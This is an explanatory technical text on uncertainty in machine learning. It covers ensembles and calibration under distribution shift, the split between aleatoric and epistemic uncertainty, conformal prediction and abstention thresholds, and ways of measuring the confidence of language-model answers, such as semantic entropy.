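Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it can't identify the pictures a model has little basis for classifying. An ensemble is meant to identify them. Engineers train the same design several times from different random starting values and average the resulting networks' probabilities. The networks mostly agree on a familiar picture, so the average stays high. If one network gives a strange picture a 95% probability of being a cat and another gives it 5%, their average is 50%.

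Bayesian methods have a similar aim. They average the predictions of all the parameter sets that could explain the data, weighted by how probable each set is, instead of relying on one set. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so engineers approximate it. With dropout, they run one network many times, switching off a random selection of its internal units on each run. With variational inference, they fit an average and a spread for each parameter, then draw values at random. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists the computing requirements, shown here as multiples of those of a single network.

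| Method | Purpose | Computing per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | A first estimate of confidence | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | Correct general over- or underconfidence on familiar data | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | Lower confidence where separately trained networks disagree | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout, k runs | Imitate an ensemble with one trained network | k | 1 |
| Variational inference, k runs | Represent uncertainty about each parameter | k | 2 |

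In tests, an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. Applying dropout or variational inference only to a network's last layer adds almost no computation, but on distorted images it gave little or no improvement over plain softmax.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues trained models with all these methods on ordinary data, then tested them on data that differed from it more and more. They distorted two sets of photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested the methods on rotated digits, newsgroup posts on new topics, and advertising records with some entries replaced at random.

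Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on the ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to the shifted data. On ImageNet, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the distortions was 0.102 for plain softmax, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for an ensemble of ten. A quarter of the distortions gave values above 0.164, 0.129 and 0.053 respectively. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help as much on the smaller set of photographs, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone. On the altered advertising records, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

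Ensembles did best overall but were far from reliable. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

These results are from 2019 and come from networks that are small by current standards, tested mostly on artificial distortions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and photographs from new places. Ensembles again improved calibration, and so did starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. Combining the two worked best.

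For single models, the most effective repair was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for fitting the temperature, about one for every ten of those images. This probably works by making the correction more cautious, which would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. For ensembles, the extra photographs often did harm, and it was better to calibrate each network in the usual way before averaging.

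Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Distorting pictures usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled the underconfidence, and the newer models' calibration improved as the distortion increased. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removed this benefit, and temperature scaling raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 0.034 on the most heavily distorted pictures.

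The improvement under distortion didn't carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and another newer design to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with the error rate. They suggest the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures, which hospitals usually don't have.

A temperature chosen on clean data does not account for later shifts in the data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that on satellite images with heavy cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. If engineers can label a few hundred examples from where the system will be used, they should fit the temperature on some of them and test it on the rest. Otherwise, they should measure calibration under the shifts they expect and treat good calibration on familiar data as weak evidence about other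 conditions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, as when a picture is too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a raccoon. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, as when it has never seen a raccoon. The distinction matters because more training pictures should help with the unfamiliar raccoon, but the blurred picture needs a better camera or a person's judgement.

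Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to measure the epistemic part. The usual formula uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that for two outcomes runs from 0 bits when one is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

If two networks both give "cat" a probability of 50%, their average prediction and each network's own prediction both have an entropy of 1 bit. The predictions are the same, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one network gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the networks and count as epistemic.

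### Can the two be separated?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes seven schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. A school that measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the possible explanations disagree would call it maximal, because the two explanations predict opposite results for the next toss. A school that counts the explanations still possible would call it almost minimal, because only two are left.

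Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two kinds of estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means they rank the inputs identically. The supposedly aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that neither of two common methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty succeeded.

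*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty can conflict with the standard measure of it. Suppose the light switch on a staircase is equally likely to be wired normally or upside down, and an assistant has data only from the kitchen, which reveal nothing about the stairs. The entropy formula counts all the uncertainty about the stair switch as epistemic, because anyone who knew the wiring would have none. Under the textbook definition, epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data, but more kitchen data won't reduce this uncertainty. Flicking the stair switch once would remove it. Young concludes that there is a further category of uncertainty, which engineers can remove only by changing where the data come from. A calibration test wouldn't reveal it, because an assistant that always answered 50% would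 be perfectly calibrated across many houses if half were wired each way.

Young also shows that ensemble disagreement can fail in this situation. The best single answer without stair data is 50%, so well-trained networks all converge on it and stop disagreeing. In a small simulation with a true epistemic uncertainty of 0.53 bits, the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, disagreement depended on the size of the random starting values. Doubling that size quadruples the variance between the networks' predictions, even with the same data. Both settings are artificial, so they show that disagreement can mislead but not how often it does in practice.

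However, some evidence suggests that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be estimated separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes models with one set of parameters for epistemic uncertainty, which learns to predict the model's errors, and another for aleatoric uncertainty, which learns to predict ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without hurting the predictions. The aleatoric estimates followed disagreement among labellers, while the epistemic ones responded more to errors and to the amount of data. But the method needs information about ambiguity, such as several people's labels for each item, and many datasets have only one label per item. It also separates two quantities that its designers chose in advance, so it doesn't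 settle how the two kinds of uncertainty should be defined.

Engineers can also test the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) proposes collecting more data where the model is uncertain, retraining it, and seeing where the uncertainty shrinks. The uncertainty that was removed was epistemic, but what remains may be epistemic too if the new data came from the wrong source, as with more records from the kitchen.

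Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two categories with the more specific question of how much a particular plan for collecting data would reduce the expected loss from a particular decision. The answer depends on the plan, which fits Young's proof. In their experiments, a disagreement score was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, but it was still better than total uncertainty for choosing which examples to label next.

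Whether uncertainty can be reduced can also depend on what the system can do. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in an ambiguous request looks irreducible if a system must answer at once, but a system that can ask a question can reduce it. For example, a home assistant can ask whether "the lights" includes the porch light.

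## Using uncertainty to give several answers or none

An unsure model can return several candidate answers instead of its single best guess, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Both options need a cut-off, which engineers can choose using examples with known answers, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

### Split conformal prediction

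Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a coverage guarantee, meaning that the set contains the true answer at a stated rate. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, keeps some labelled examples out of training and uses them only to choose the cut-off. Suppose a home assistant estimates the probability that the user meant each device in a house. Its makers have 999 held-out requests and will accept sets that miss the right device 10% of the time.

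1. They score each held-out request. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right device, so a right device with a probability of 70% scores 0.3.
2. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose this score is 0.85.
3. For a new request, the assistant returns every device that would score 0.85 or less, which means every device with a probability of at least 15%.

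Suppose the set contains every device to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 55% to the hall lamp, 25% to the porch light, 12% to the night light and 8% to the fan, the set contains the hall lamp and the porch light. If a clearer request leads the model to assign 97% to one device, the set contains only that device. If no device reaches 15%, the set is empty, and engineers often add the most probable device, which can only raise coverage.

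The method also works when the model predicts a number, with the size of the error as the score. If a model predicts how long a room takes to warm up and the 900th smallest error is 6 minutes, a prediction of 20 minutes becomes a range from 14 to 26 minutes.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the held-out requests and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. When the new request's score is ranked together with the 999 old ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It falls within the cut-off exactly when it ranks among the lowest 900, so the set contains the right device with probability 900/1,000, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

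The formula adds 1 to the number of examples because the cut-off would otherwise be too low. With ten held-out examples and a 90% target, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, and a new score would fall within it only nine times in 11, or 82% of the time. Adding 1 moves the cut-off to the tenth smallest score, which raises this to 91%. With eight examples, the formula requires a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer.

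This argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any model, including a very bad one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of answers, large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate but otherwise useless.

Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score above produces the smallest sets on average, but these sets tend to miss the true answer too often on hard cases and too rarely on easy ones. An alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one. With a cut-off of 0.9 on that score, the assistant would add devices from most to least likely until their total probability reached 90%, so the unclear request would get three devices instead of two.

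The held-out examples must stay out of training because a model usually does better on examples it has already seen. If it trained on them, their scores would be too low, and so would the cut-off. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, also describe a "full" version that uses all the data both to train the model and to set the cut-off. It retrains the model with each possible answer to the new case in turn, so the new case gets the same treatment as the old ones. This makes better use of the data, but retraining a large network for every candidate answer to every request would take too much computation for most developers.

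### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over several things, including which held-out examples were drawn. Once the makers fix a cut-off, its true coverage is also fixed, a little above or below 90%. Across draws of 999 examples, this coverage follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so it usually lies between 88% and 92%. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 points. Makers who want to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage can use a stricter cut-off, which with 999 examples is about the 915th smallest score.

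The guarantee is also an average over users. If the sets contain the right device 95% of the time for nine-tenths of users and 45% of the time for the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The second group might be people with an accent that was rare in the training data. The guarantee would still hold, even though their sets would omit the right device more than half the time.

If a system acts alone on sets with one answer and asks about the rest, it can have high overall coverage and still often be wrong when it acts alone. Suppose an assistant picks a single device for 600 of 1,000 requests and is right 84% of the time, while the other 400 requests get larger sets that contain the right device 99% of the time. Coverage is (504 + 396)/1,000 = 90%, but the assistant is wrong on 16% of the requests it acts on alone. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately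 by group and by set size, and reporting the lowest figure.

### Why exact coverage for every input is impossible

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each particular input, which is called conditional coverage. This is possible when inputs take only a few values, such as which of four buttons a user pressed. When inputs vary so finely that no exact input recurs, as with speech recordings, it is impossible in any useful sense unless engineers assume something about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. For numerical predictions, guaranteeing conditional coverage without such assumptions would require ranges of infinite average width.

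The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues takes any recording and any device, say the fan, and compares the real world with a second one. The second world is identical except that a tiny share ε of all requests consists of this recording, with the fan always the right answer to it. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input in every world must include the fan for this recording at least 90% of the time in the second world. But a sample of n requests differs between the two worlds with a probability of at most nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must include the fan at least 90% of the time in the real world too.

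The same reasoning applies to every other device, so in a house with 50 devices, the average set would contain at least 45 of them. A method would do just as well if it ignored the request and listed all the devices 90% of the time and none the rest of the time.

Limiting the guarantee to large groups helps only somewhat. Suppose the makers want 90% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of requests. They can get it by running the ordinary method at 99%, because a group that size with more than 10% misses would push the overall miss rate above 1%. But this makes the sets much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this crude approach. The difficulty is that "every possible group" includes arbitrary collections of requests that nobody would think to name.

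### Group-wise, weighted and adaptive versions

If the makers can name the groups that matter, they can run the method separately in each one. For a group with 99 held-out requests, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of that group's scores. This guarantees 90% coverage within every named group, provided that the held-out and new requests are exchangeable within it and the software can tell which group a new request belongs to. People for whom the model works badly will usually get longer lists. These are less misleading than short lists that omit the right answer, but the model is no more accurate for those people than before.

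A related version guarantees coverage separately for each true answer. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that should be reliable both for patients with cancer and for those without. The true answer isn't known in advance, so the system compares each candidate answer with its own cut-off. This requires enough held-out examples of every answer, which can be hard to find for rare diseases.

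Weighted conformal prediction deals with a known change in the mix of inputs. In the earlier camera example, night images made up 5% of the test data and 40% of the images in use. Suppose the sets cover 92% of day images and 52% of night images. Coverage is then 90% on the test data but only 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 52% = 76% in use. The method gives each held-out image the same weight as in the earlier example, then raises the cut-off until the images within it carry 90% of the total weight, with an allowance for the weight of the new image.

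The guarantee holds under the same conditions as reweighting a test result: the weights must be correct, the right answers must not have changed, and the held-out data must include every kind of image. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the method is useful only when engineers can estimate the weights. The method also restores only average coverage, so coverage at night may still be well below 90%.

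An adaptive version does not assume exchangeability and adjusts the cut-off as results come in. It might, for example, raise the cut-off by 0.045 after each miss and lower it by 0.005 after each success, so that the changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a cut-off above 1 accepts every answer and then falls, while a cut-off below 0 accepts none and then rises. Because this stops the cut-off from drifting far outside that range, the miss rate after 1,000 predictions must be within about 2 percentage points of 10%, even if conditions have changed unpredictably.

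This version needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a home assistant may never learn which lamp the user meant. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average. The misses could all come during the same snowstorm, and a system that returned every possible answer nine times and none the tenth time would still meet a 90% target.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

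A system that can pass a case to a person has to decide when doing so is worthwhile. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1 and the reviewer is always right. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of using it is 10 × (1 − p). The system should abstain when

10 × (1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.9.

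In general, a system should abstain when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is below 1 − (cost of review)/(cost of error). The earlier rule for when an assistant should ask a clarifying question uses the same calculation, with the annoyance of a question in place of the cost of review.

The penalty often depends on the kind of mistake. If wrongly switching off the stair lamp has a penalty of 100 and asking a question has a penalty of 1, the assistant needs to be at least 99% sure before it switches off that lamp. If wrongly leaving a lamp on has a penalty of only 0.5, the assistant should never ask before leaving one on, because asking is worse than the mistake. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one of these decisions.

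The rule also assumes calibrated probabilities. The earlier doorbell camera gave 600 of its 1,000 predictions a confidence of 95% but was right on only 90% of them. With a threshold of 90%, it answers those 600 and refers the other 400 to a person. If its stated confidence were accurate, this would cost 600 × 0.05 × 10 + 400 = 700. Because the camera is overconfident, the actual cost is 600 × 0.10 × 10 + 400 = 1,000, the same as having a person review everything.

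### Risk-coverage curves

People don't always know in advance how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, so it helps to see how a system would perform at every threshold. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases a system answers (the risk) against the share of cases it answers (the coverage). In conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer.

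| Doorbell camera answers | Coverage | Risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence only | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 75% confidence and above | 90% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows the best possible result for a model that is right 80% of the time. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 80% of cases without error, and any further answers would be wrong. If it gave every answer the same confidence, its error rate would stay at 20% however many cases it answered, because it could only abstain at random.

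Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between a real model's curve and this ideal to five causes. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that some answers are impossible to predict from the input, and it is the only cause that cannot be fixed. The other four are that the model may be too simple, its confidence may rank cases in the wrong order, the test set may be small, and training may have gone imperfectly or conditions may have changed.

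In their experiments on small photographs in 100 categories, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap to that curve largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions changes the order of the cases.

When there are more than two categories, temperature scaling can slightly change the order in which the system accepts inputs. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has a confidence of 58% and another 51%. At a temperature of 3, these become 41% and 43%, so the system would accept the second input first. Such swaps require an unusual combination of scores and have little effect on the overall curve.

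The researchers also suggest a test for whether better ordering is possible. Engineers train a small second model to predict, from the first model's internal features, whether its answer is right. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the first model's confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence does not reflect. This happened with ordinary networks on the 100-category photographs and on a collection of car pictures, but hardly at all with ensembles.

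### Setting the threshold

Engineers should choose the threshold on labelled data that they didn't use for training. Suppose a clinic has 2,000 held-out cases and wants the model to be wrong on fewer than 5% of the cases it answers.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 42 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 1,500 | 66 | 4.4% | 5.4% |

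The clinic should choose 0.90. The sample error rate at 0.85 is also below 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes the clinic more likely to approve an unsafe threshold by chance. To limit this risk, the clinic can list the thresholds in advance, test them starting with the strictest, and stop at the first whose upper limit is too high. It would then approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on its list passed, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The strictest threshold must still leave at least 59 answered cases, the minimum for a 5% limit under the zero-failure bound.

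Sometimes the number of reviewers determines the threshold instead. If they can check 20% of cases, engineers can set the threshold so that the model answers 80% of the held-out cases. With 500 held-out cases, the share the model answers in use will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so the reviewers need some spare time.

### Abstention under changed conditions

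All of this assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested what happens when they don't. In one experiment, they trained networks on ordinary photographs in ten categories and tested them on copies altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. In another, they tested cancer detection on data from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data.

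In both cases, the model's curve fell further below the ideal as conditions moved away from the training data. Abstention separated easy cases from hard ones less well, and the models made more mistakes with high confidence. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention needs a separate safeguard, such as a detector for changed conditions or a method of ranking cases that is more robust to such changes.

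The result is worrying, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The ideal curve depends on a model's overall accuracy, so a less accurate model has more room to fall short of it. A model that is right 95% of the time can't be more than 5 percentage points below the ideal on average, even if it abstains at random, whereas one that is right 70% of the time can be 30 points below. Heavy corruption also removes information from a picture, so part of the gap may come from images that no model could classify. The experiments show that abstention protects users less under these changes, but not how much of the loss comes from worse confidence scores. They also include only one real change of hospital.

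A threshold can fail without users noticing. Suppose the clinic's model answers 60% of cases and gets 3.5% of those wrong, while at a second clinic it answers 58% and gets 12% of those wrong. The number of referrals looks normal, so nobody learns about the extra errors until someone checks a sample of the answered cases. Conformal sets can fail in the same way when the new cases are not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

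### Who can use a set of five answers

A set of answers is helpful to someone who can find out which one is right. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users, an expert who can check every candidate and a person who picks one at random. If a set of five contains the right answer 90% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 18%. Even with sets of two, the guesser is right only 45% of the time. If the model's top answer is right 80% of the time, the guesser would do far better with that answer alone. The paper simulates its users, so it doesn't show how real people behave.

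A doctor can work with five possible diagnoses because further tests can rule some of them out. A home assistant can't switch on five lamps to see which one the user wanted. If only two are likely, it can ask "the hall lamp or the porch light?", but few people would listen to a spoken list of five. Sorting the answers from most to least probable helps a user who would otherwise guess.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes a natural way for a program to act on a prediction set, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. Suppose one drug is likely to lower a patient's blood pressure by 5 to 25 points and another by 10 to 15. The program would choose the second, because its worst likely result is a drop of 10 points rather than 5. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't account for how probable each outcome is, or for outcomes outside the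 set, which have a one-in-ten chance of occurring under a 90% guarantee.

Caution of this kind works poorly when the sets are large, because a long list of possibilities nearly always includes something bad about every action. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports that sets were often large on very ambiguous tasks such as tutoring, where the best teaching strategy was unclear, and that this could worsen choices based on the worst case. In one test on reviewing, considering more candidates improved choices based on average value but worsened those based on the worst case.

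### When the system refers most cases

Abstention suits decisions that need one answer and have a competent person available, but a system can look excellent by answering very few cases. Suppose a model receives 10,000 cases a day, answers 3,000 with 2% errors and refers the other 7,000 to people. With the earlier costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, the total is 600 + 7,000 = 7,600, compared with 10,000 if people reviewed everything. This saves 24%, but at three minutes each, the reviews still take 350 hours a day. A report that gave only the 98% accuracy would leave out these reviews, which make up most of the total.

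Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but that cost can rise when referrals pile up. If an error costs 10 and a backlog raises the cost of each review from 1 to 3, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 70%, so the system should answer more cases itself. When people can review only a fixed number of cases, the system should refer those with the highest expected cost of error. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are right, which someone has to check separately.

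Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier evidence that a model that abstains can refer some groups much more often than others and so widen existing disparities. Rabanser shows that an organisation can also do this deliberately, by manipulating a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. A lender, for example, could make its model appear unsure about applicants from one district and then never review their applications. Rabanser's defence combines calibration audits, which can reveal that the model's accuracy exceeds its stated confidence, with cryptographic checks on the model's outputs. For an ordinary deployment, a good start is to publish each group's referral rate and waiting time alongside the error rate.

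## Measuring uncertainty in the answers of language models

A language model writes its answer freely, whereas a classifier gives a probability for every answer on a fixed list. Evaluators therefore have to turn the language model's text into a confidence score before they can check calibration or set a threshold for abstaining.

### Why the probability of a text is not the probability of its claim

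A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often three or four characters long, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 90%, the answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Engineers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corresponds to 90% here. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues point out that this correction has little theoretical justification in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

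Averaging also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model gives a probability of 30% each to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", and 10% to "Lyon". The answer Paris has a total probability of 90%, even though no single wording has more than 30%.

A question may also have several right answers. If a model must name one of the two main sides in the English Civil War and picks each half the time, each answer has a probability of 50%, although both are correct. An unclear question can split the probability in the same way. Finally, a popular misconception can have a high probability because many people have written it down.

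### The main measures

| Measure | Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply or average the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Text only | A few words |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true, and read the probability of "True" | Token probabilities | A short request, often with extra sampled answers |
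| Sampling agreement | Generate several answers and count how many match the most common one | Text only | Several full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Group sampled answers by meaning and measure their spread | Token probabilities, or text only in a simpler version | Several full answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right | Internal activations and labelled examples | Almost none after training |

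The choice of method for measuring uncertainty often depends on how much access evaluators have to the model. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) could test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that use text, because those models do not expose token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence, given as a percentage, is the easiest measure to get, but the model generates it as text, and it isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy. It does reflect more than the token probabilities, though. In a Gemma model, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what token probabilities explained.

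In small models, other measures can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, which gave the highest confidence to 97.7% of its answers but was right only 57% of the time. The AUROC was 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities. Probes scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on which layer of the network they used.

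### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to ignore differences in wording. Suppose someone asks a home assistant what year the local library opened.

1. The software samples ten answers to the same question.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model can make this judgement.
3. It calculates the entropy of the groups.

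Suppose seven answers give 1912 in various wordings, two give 1921 and one gives 1931. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

This calculation uses natural logarithms. In bits, the unit used earlier for ensembles, the result is 1.16. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. If the software compared wording instead of meaning, and all ten answers were phrased differently, the entropy would be 2.30 even though seven of them agree.

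The calculation above is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. Neither version gives the probability that an answer is wrong, so engineers still need labelled examples to choose a cut-off. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since an answer that the model gives 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of not appearing in any of them.

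The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, which made a correct answer look unreliable. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a variant that groups answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it doesn't need a model to judge whether one answer implies another.

### Errors that repeat

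Sampling works well when a model makes up a different answer each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The semantic entropy of these answers is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three samples.

They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, but the right answer is 1. The entropy of two groups cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so these ten wrong answers look more reliable than the library answers. Taking more samples would not have fixed this, and if the model had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero.

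Farquhar and colleagues state that they aim to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and not errors that a model has learned from its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other rather than whether they are correct.

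Comparing sampled answers cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 80 of those are repeated errors, even a perfect detector of disagreement catches only 120. Persistent errors can be common in a small model. Gemma 3 4B got all ten samples wrong on 36.5% of 2,000 questions, although its wrong answers to the same question may have differed. To catch a repeated error, engineers need evidence from outside the model, such as a calculator, a database or a search.

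### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld the background passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. For each question, they graded one answer generated with little randomness and sampled ten more to measure uncertainty.

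Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled training examples.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and checked 150 claims from the biographies. The software turned each claim into questions, then compared the claim with three new answers to each question. Discrete semantic entropy did better than the alternatives overall, but P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than about 20% of claims.

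These results showed that grouping answers by meaning helps, but the models tested are now very old. P(True) also improved with model size, so asking a model about its own answer might work better in stronger models.

### Newer comparisons

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on three open models that write out long reasoning before answering. They compared stated confidence with agreement among samples on 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice, and also averaged the two into a combined score. For example, if two samples agree and their average stated confidence is 85%, the combined score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925.

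| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined, eight samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A score combining agreement between samples with stated confidence performed better with two samples than either measure alone did with eight. Using fewer samples saves computation, since each one requires a full chain of reasoning, which could run to 60,000 tokens in these tests. With two samples, agreement can take only two values, so stated confidence adds a lot of detail.

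*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of measuring uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming. In the tests without written reasoning, two measures of similarity among sampled answers, Deg and EigV, had the best overall rank. The plain probability of the whole answer came next, ahead of methods that prompt the model to judge its own answers. But the ranking changed with the task, and the differences were often small. On trivia with the smallest Qwen3 model, the AUROC was 0.70 for both Deg and semantic entropy, 0.68 for the probability of the answer, and 0.58 for stated confidence.

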